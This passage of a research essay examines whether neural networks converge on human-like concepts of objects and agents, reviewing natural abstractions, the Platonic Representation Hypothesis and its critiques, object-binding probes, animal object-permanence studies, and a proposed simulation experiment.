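Wentworth studies this question because people care about things like trees and other people, not the quantum states that make them up. To keep children away from a road, an AI system needs to recognize the same things as children and roads that we do. If the system had already learned these concepts, its designers would only have to find them inside the network and refer to them in its goal. Researchers could also interpret its internal activity more easily. Wentworth hopes eventually to build an "abstraction thermometer", a tool that would find the natural abstractions in any environment and present them in a standard form.

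AI systems that share our concepts of objects and agents might still not share our abstract concepts. Another commenter on Wentworth's post points out that the human concept of a tree depends mostly on trees, whereas the concept of justice also depends on our social instincts and evolutionary history. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports that, when asked about abstract concepts, language models gave more verbal associations than people did and mentioned internal states and emotions less. The models' answers resembled one another's much more than they resembled people's, so AI systems could converge on concepts that differ from ours.

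*Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*, a 2023 review of Wentworth's work, separates the hypothesis that many systems learn similar abstractions from the mathematical description of those abstractions. The hypothesis could be true even if natural latents are the wrong description.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks trained in different ways and on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name compares pictures and text to the shadows in Plato's cave, which are all that the prisoners see of real things. Huh and colleagues expect convergence because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, because larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and because networks tend toward simple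 solutions.

They measure the similarity of two networks as follows:

1. They give both networks the same items. To compare a vision model with a language model, they give one the pictures and the other the captions.
2. For each item, they find the k other items that each network represents most similarly.
3. They count how many items appear in both lists and divide by k.
4. They average the result over all items.

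Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more similar to one another. Better language models tended to be more similar to vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. The score is the average share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common, measured on 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions. Unrelated networks would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01, so 0.16 is far above chance, but it means that fewer than two neighbours in ten match. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this counts as strong agreement.

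They also prove convergence for an idealised world. Their learners judge whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together in time. With enough data, the similarity between the learners' representations of a and b approaches this value, plus a constant:

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

This compares how often a and b occur together with how often they would do so by chance. If every picture and caption records an event completely, the frequencies are the same for pictures and captions, and so are the similarities. Hidden objects break this assumption, because a screen with a ball behind it can look exactly like a screen with nothing behind it.

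Later researchers disagree about what the similarity scores show. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some measures give larger networks higher scores even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks score higher by chance, and deeper ones give researchers more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the items so that each picture had the wrong caption, then measured how high the scores still went. After the correction, measures that compare all the items at once mostly lost their upward trend, but the networks still overlapped in which items they placed close together.

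In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the number of items from 1,024 to 15 million. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, again with ten neighbours. In a large collection, the vision model might match a car with another in the same pose, while the language model matches it with another of the same make. When they instead set the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection, the agreement stayed stable. They conclude that the models share broad categories but not finer structure.

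You, Jang and colleagues (*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, 2026) argue that agreement extends beyond close neighbours. They joined all the items in each network's representation with the shortest possible set of links and found that larger models shared more of these links, although the distances between items matched much less closely. However, Shi, Han and colleagues (*From Plato to Aristotle*, 2026) calculate that about 88% of the links shared between vision and language models join an item to its nearest neighbour, so they add little to the earlier measure. They also show that Gröger and colleagues' correction can itself remove a trend, and that the overlap in Koepke and colleagues' test fell partly because ten neighbours cover a smaller region in a larger collection. Whether networks converge on more than local similarities is still open.

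None of these measures tests for object permanence. Two networks could both represent pictures of dogs as similar and both lose track of a dog that goes behind a sofa. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) emphasises that the score also depends on the items researchers choose. Agreement on captioned pictures is therefore weak evidence of agreement on videos of hidden balls.

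### What convergence should predict

If different learners really acquire the same concepts of objects and agents, we should expect four things:

- **The same successes.** Learners should pass the same tests, as long as they can see and remember what the tests require.
- **The same errors.** If a concept leaves something out, everyone who has it should make the resulting mistakes. Shared errors are better evidence than shared successes, because there are many ways to be wrong. Errors due to poor eyesight or memory don't count.
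- **Similar internal structure.** The networks need not use the same code, but there should be a fairly simple translation between their codes.
- **Stability.** A change of design or training data should make little difference, provided that the learner is capable and the data show the same kind of world.

The earlier comparisons of infants and machines mostly concern successes and errors. Research on object binding gives better evidence about structure and stability. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to judge whether two patches of a picture belonged to the same object. A probe that always answered "different" would be right 72.6% of the time.

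| Network | How it learned | Best probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Matching different views of the same picture | 90.2% |
| Supervised network | Labelled pictures | 84.2% |
| CLIP | Matching pictures with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | Filling in missing pixels | 76.3% |

Removing this signal from a network's activations made its performance worse, so the network apparently used it. But MAE had little of the signal, although all four networks share the same general design, so the concept, if it is one, depends on the training method.

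The signal may also fall short of a concept of an object. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that it weakens as two patches of the same object get farther apart. It is also weaker for large objects and less reliable at separating two objects of the same class. It seems to reflect whether nearby patches belong together more than where a whole object begins and ends. Infants in the rod experiment relied on common motion, so they and these networks seem to use different cues.

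In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested convergence in networks that predict how a scene will change after an action. They trained the same kind of predictor with several vision encoders on five simulated tasks, such as navigating a maze and moving a rope. In most tasks, predictors with the SigLIP and MAE encoders became more similar to one with DINOv2 as training went on. The similarity usually dropped early in training before it rose again, so it wasn't just carried over from the encoders.

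The predictor with ResNet, an older encoder with a different design, did not converge. It was also much worse at some tasks, succeeding at one pushing task 26% of the time, compared with 90% for the predictor with the smallest DINOv2. Either ResNet's design or the predictor's poor performance could explain the lack of convergence, since Huh and colleagues expect only capable networks to converge. Every predictor had the same design, so the cases that did converge are weak evidence that different designs converge.

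The table compares the predictions with these results and the earlier ones.

| Prediction | Objects | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Same successes | Partly: infants and V-JEPA both react when a briefly hidden object fails to persist, but only infants react to violations of solidity | Partly: infants and networks expect efficient routes, but most networks fail to link a goal to an object |
| Same errors | Mostly not: V-JEPA is slightly sensitive to inertia, while young infants are not, though V-JEPA and adults have trouble with some of the same videos | Mostly not: one later network resembled infants in its response to inefficient agents |
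| Similar internal structure | Mixed: many networks share broad categories, but the same-object signal varies | Almost untested |
| Stability | Weak: V-JEPA's results depend heavily on its training videos | Weak: networks with different designs pass different tasks, and the one in AGENT did much worse on an unfamiliar kind of trial |

The evidence is somewhat better for objects than for agents, but even for objects the predictions largely fail. V-JEPA's expectations about hidden objects also raise a problem for Wentworth's view that no concepts lie between natural abstractions. Unless poor memory alone explains why these expectations are so short-lived, V-JEPA has something close to object permanence, so concepts can be nearly the same and still differ.

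Nobody has compared infants' internal representations with a network's on these tests. *A neural substrate for object permanence in monkey inferotemporal cortex* (2016) suggests one way to make such a comparison in animals. Researchers trained two macaques only to keep their eyes on the centre of a screen. An object appeared, a second shape passed in front of it, and then either the same object or a different one came into view. The researchers compared how neurons responded to the same picture when it was expected and when it was not. The same sequence could be shown to a video predictor to see whether its activations change in a similar way.

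### Other animals

Animals are useful for testing convergence because they don't learn from human text or video. Researchers have tested many species for object permanence with a series of search tasks based on Piaget's stages. In Stage 4, the animal finds an object it saw someone hide. In Stage 6, it must infer a movement it couldn't see. For example, the experimenter puts food under a small cup, moves the cup behind a screen, leaves the food there, and brings out the empty cup. The animal passes if it then looks behind the screen.

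*Development of cognition in corvids* (Miller, Claisse and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on young corvids, the birds of the crow family. Every corvid species tested beyond Stage 4 showed at least some evidence of reaching Stage 6, as have great apes and parrots. Corvids may have evolved this ability because they often store food and find it again later, but apes and parrots can also pass the tests, and they don't store food.

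The abilities also develop in a similar order. Ravens reached Stage 4 at about 54 days, Stage 5 at 89 days and Stage 6 at around 110 days. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) describes a comparison of two bird and eleven mammal species in which ravens developed much faster than the others but in a broadly similar pattern. The similar order is only weak evidence of convergence, because the later tasks are harder and most learners would probably pass them later.

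Search tasks can also measure other skills. Fourteen New Caledonian crows all failed a version of the A-not-B test. Practice at following food in a human hand improved their performance, but training in self-control did not. Perhaps the crows understood that the food still existed but had trouble following the experimenter's hand. Miller and colleagues warn that an animal's body, its previous learning and accidental cues from experimenters may affect the results.

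Tests that measure surprise give mixed results. *Dogs' expectations about occlusion events* (2023) reports that dogs looked longer when a ball disappeared behind a pole or failed to appear between two screens. Their pupils also widened, and in another experiment they spent longer exploring the objects after a similar event. In *Quantifying 'surprise' in capuchin monkeys* (2026), however, an unexpected event had no detectable effect on how long the monkeys dug, how much food they ate or how long they explored the apparatus. The monkeys may have noticed the event without changing their behaviour, so the result is weak evidence that they had no expectation.

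There is less evidence about goals. Schwob, Bettle and colleagues (2025), in *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind*, gave 97 macaques a version of Woodward's reaching experiment. After correction for baseline looking, the monkeys as a group looked longer when the person's goal changed. However, every monkey saw the events in the same order, so declining interest could have affected the difference. *Perception of animacy leads to expectation of goal-directed behaviour in dogs* (2026) reports that dogs form this expectation, but found no significant difference between its groups in how long they looked at the objects.

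The animal evidence for object permanence is broader than the machine evidence, but it has a different weakness. Birds and mammals have evolved separately for some 300 million years, yet they may have inherited a simple form of object permanence from a common ancestor, in which case it would have evolved once rather than twice. They also all have bodies and need to find food. Animals can show that object permanence doesn't depend on human data, but not that it would arise without evolution. Machines can show that it would arise without evolution, but not that it is independent of human data.

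### Inheritance from people

Machines may have acquired human-like concepts from people instead of working them out from the world. Video may be one source of these concepts, because people who film something usually keep the object of interest in view, point the camera at whoever is acting, and stop when the action is over. V-JEPA did best on IntPhys after training on instructional videos, which people make so that others can follow what someone is doing with objects. Even video from cameras worn on children's heads partly reflects what interested the children. The human influence is stronger when training includes text. As a commenter on Wentworth's post notes, learning the concepts that English speakers use helps a system predict English captions.

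This explanation fits *The Grounding Gap* well, because language models that learn from similar text should resemble one another. It also fits the agreement between vision and language models about broad categories. It explains V-JEPA's results less completely, because V-JEPA had no captions stating that a hidden ball persists. People may have chosen what to film, but physics determined how the balls in the videos behaved.

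The tests introduce another bias because researchers look for objects, goals and physical principles that humans already recognise. The probes for object binding, for instance, learned from pictures in which people had marked the objects. A network might also group things in ways that no human would, perhaps by how hard they are to predict, and these tests would miss it. The tests can find human concepts in a network but can't show that those are the main concepts it uses. Huh and colleagues mention a related bias, that researchers building AI systems often aim for human-like performance and favour designs that suit the available hardware.

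Systems can also pass the same test using different internal representations. Koepke and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which networks behaved alike although their representations did not match. V-JEPA 2's distributed representation of motion is also unlike the physics engine that some psychologists propose for infants. Learners with different representations may still have converged if a simple translation links them, but if the translation needs a powerful new network, that network may create the concept rather than detect one that was already there.

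Programmers built the concepts into some of the systems with the best results on agents, such as the inverse planner that almost solved the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, so those results are not evidence of convergence. Without such systems, the evidence for convergence on concepts of agents comes mainly from expectations of efficient movement and from one network that learned to follow an object to its new place.

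### An experiment to separate the explanations

The chick experiments, which compared animals raised in worlds where object permanence was true or false, provide a model for a better test. Researchers could do something similar with networks, while also controlling the camera and the network's design:

1. They simulate a world of particles, some of which stick together in lumps. The program keeps no list of objects, so nobody has defined what counts as one. This also follows Wentworth's suggestion of looking for abstractions in detailed, low-level simulations.
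2. They make a second world that looks the same, except that any lump that goes behind one screen comes out from behind another.
3. They film each world twice, once with a camera that moves at random and once with a camera that follows moving lumps, as a person would.
4. They train several different kinds of network on each set of videos, without text or labels.
5. They test every network on new matched videos, with lumps hidden for various lengths of time. They also change the networks' activations to find out whether any information about hidden lumps affects the predictions.

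The possible results would favour different explanations:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All designs learn the rule of their own world, whichever camera they learned from | Convergence through exposure to the same world |
| Networks learn the rule only from the camera that follows lumps | Inheritance from the way people film |
| Only some designs learn the rule | The network's design matters as much as the world |
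| Networks expect lumps to persist normally in both worlds | An expectation built into the design or the learning method |
| No network learns either rule | The test was too hard or the training inadequate |

If networks behaved the same way whichever world they had learned from, as the chicks did, that would be evidence against the idea that networks simply learn the structure of their surroundings.

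A version for agents would be harder, because researchers would have to create goals without programming them in. They could start with lumps that move themselves at random and, over many generations, copy those that happen to reach a particular kind of food. In a comparison world, they could keep the lumps that follow a fixed route. They would then swap the positions of two foods and check where each network predicts a lump will go. If networks of every design predicted that lumps in the first world would follow the food and lumps in the second would keep to their route, the networks would have learned the difference between a goal and a habit from the lumps' behaviour.

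Researchers would still choose the forces between particles and the designs of the networks. If all the networks were transformers, for example, their agreement could come from what transformers have in common. The experiment should include networks that are as different as possible. Each should first pass a simple prediction test with everything in view, so that a poor learner doesn't count as evidence against convergence.
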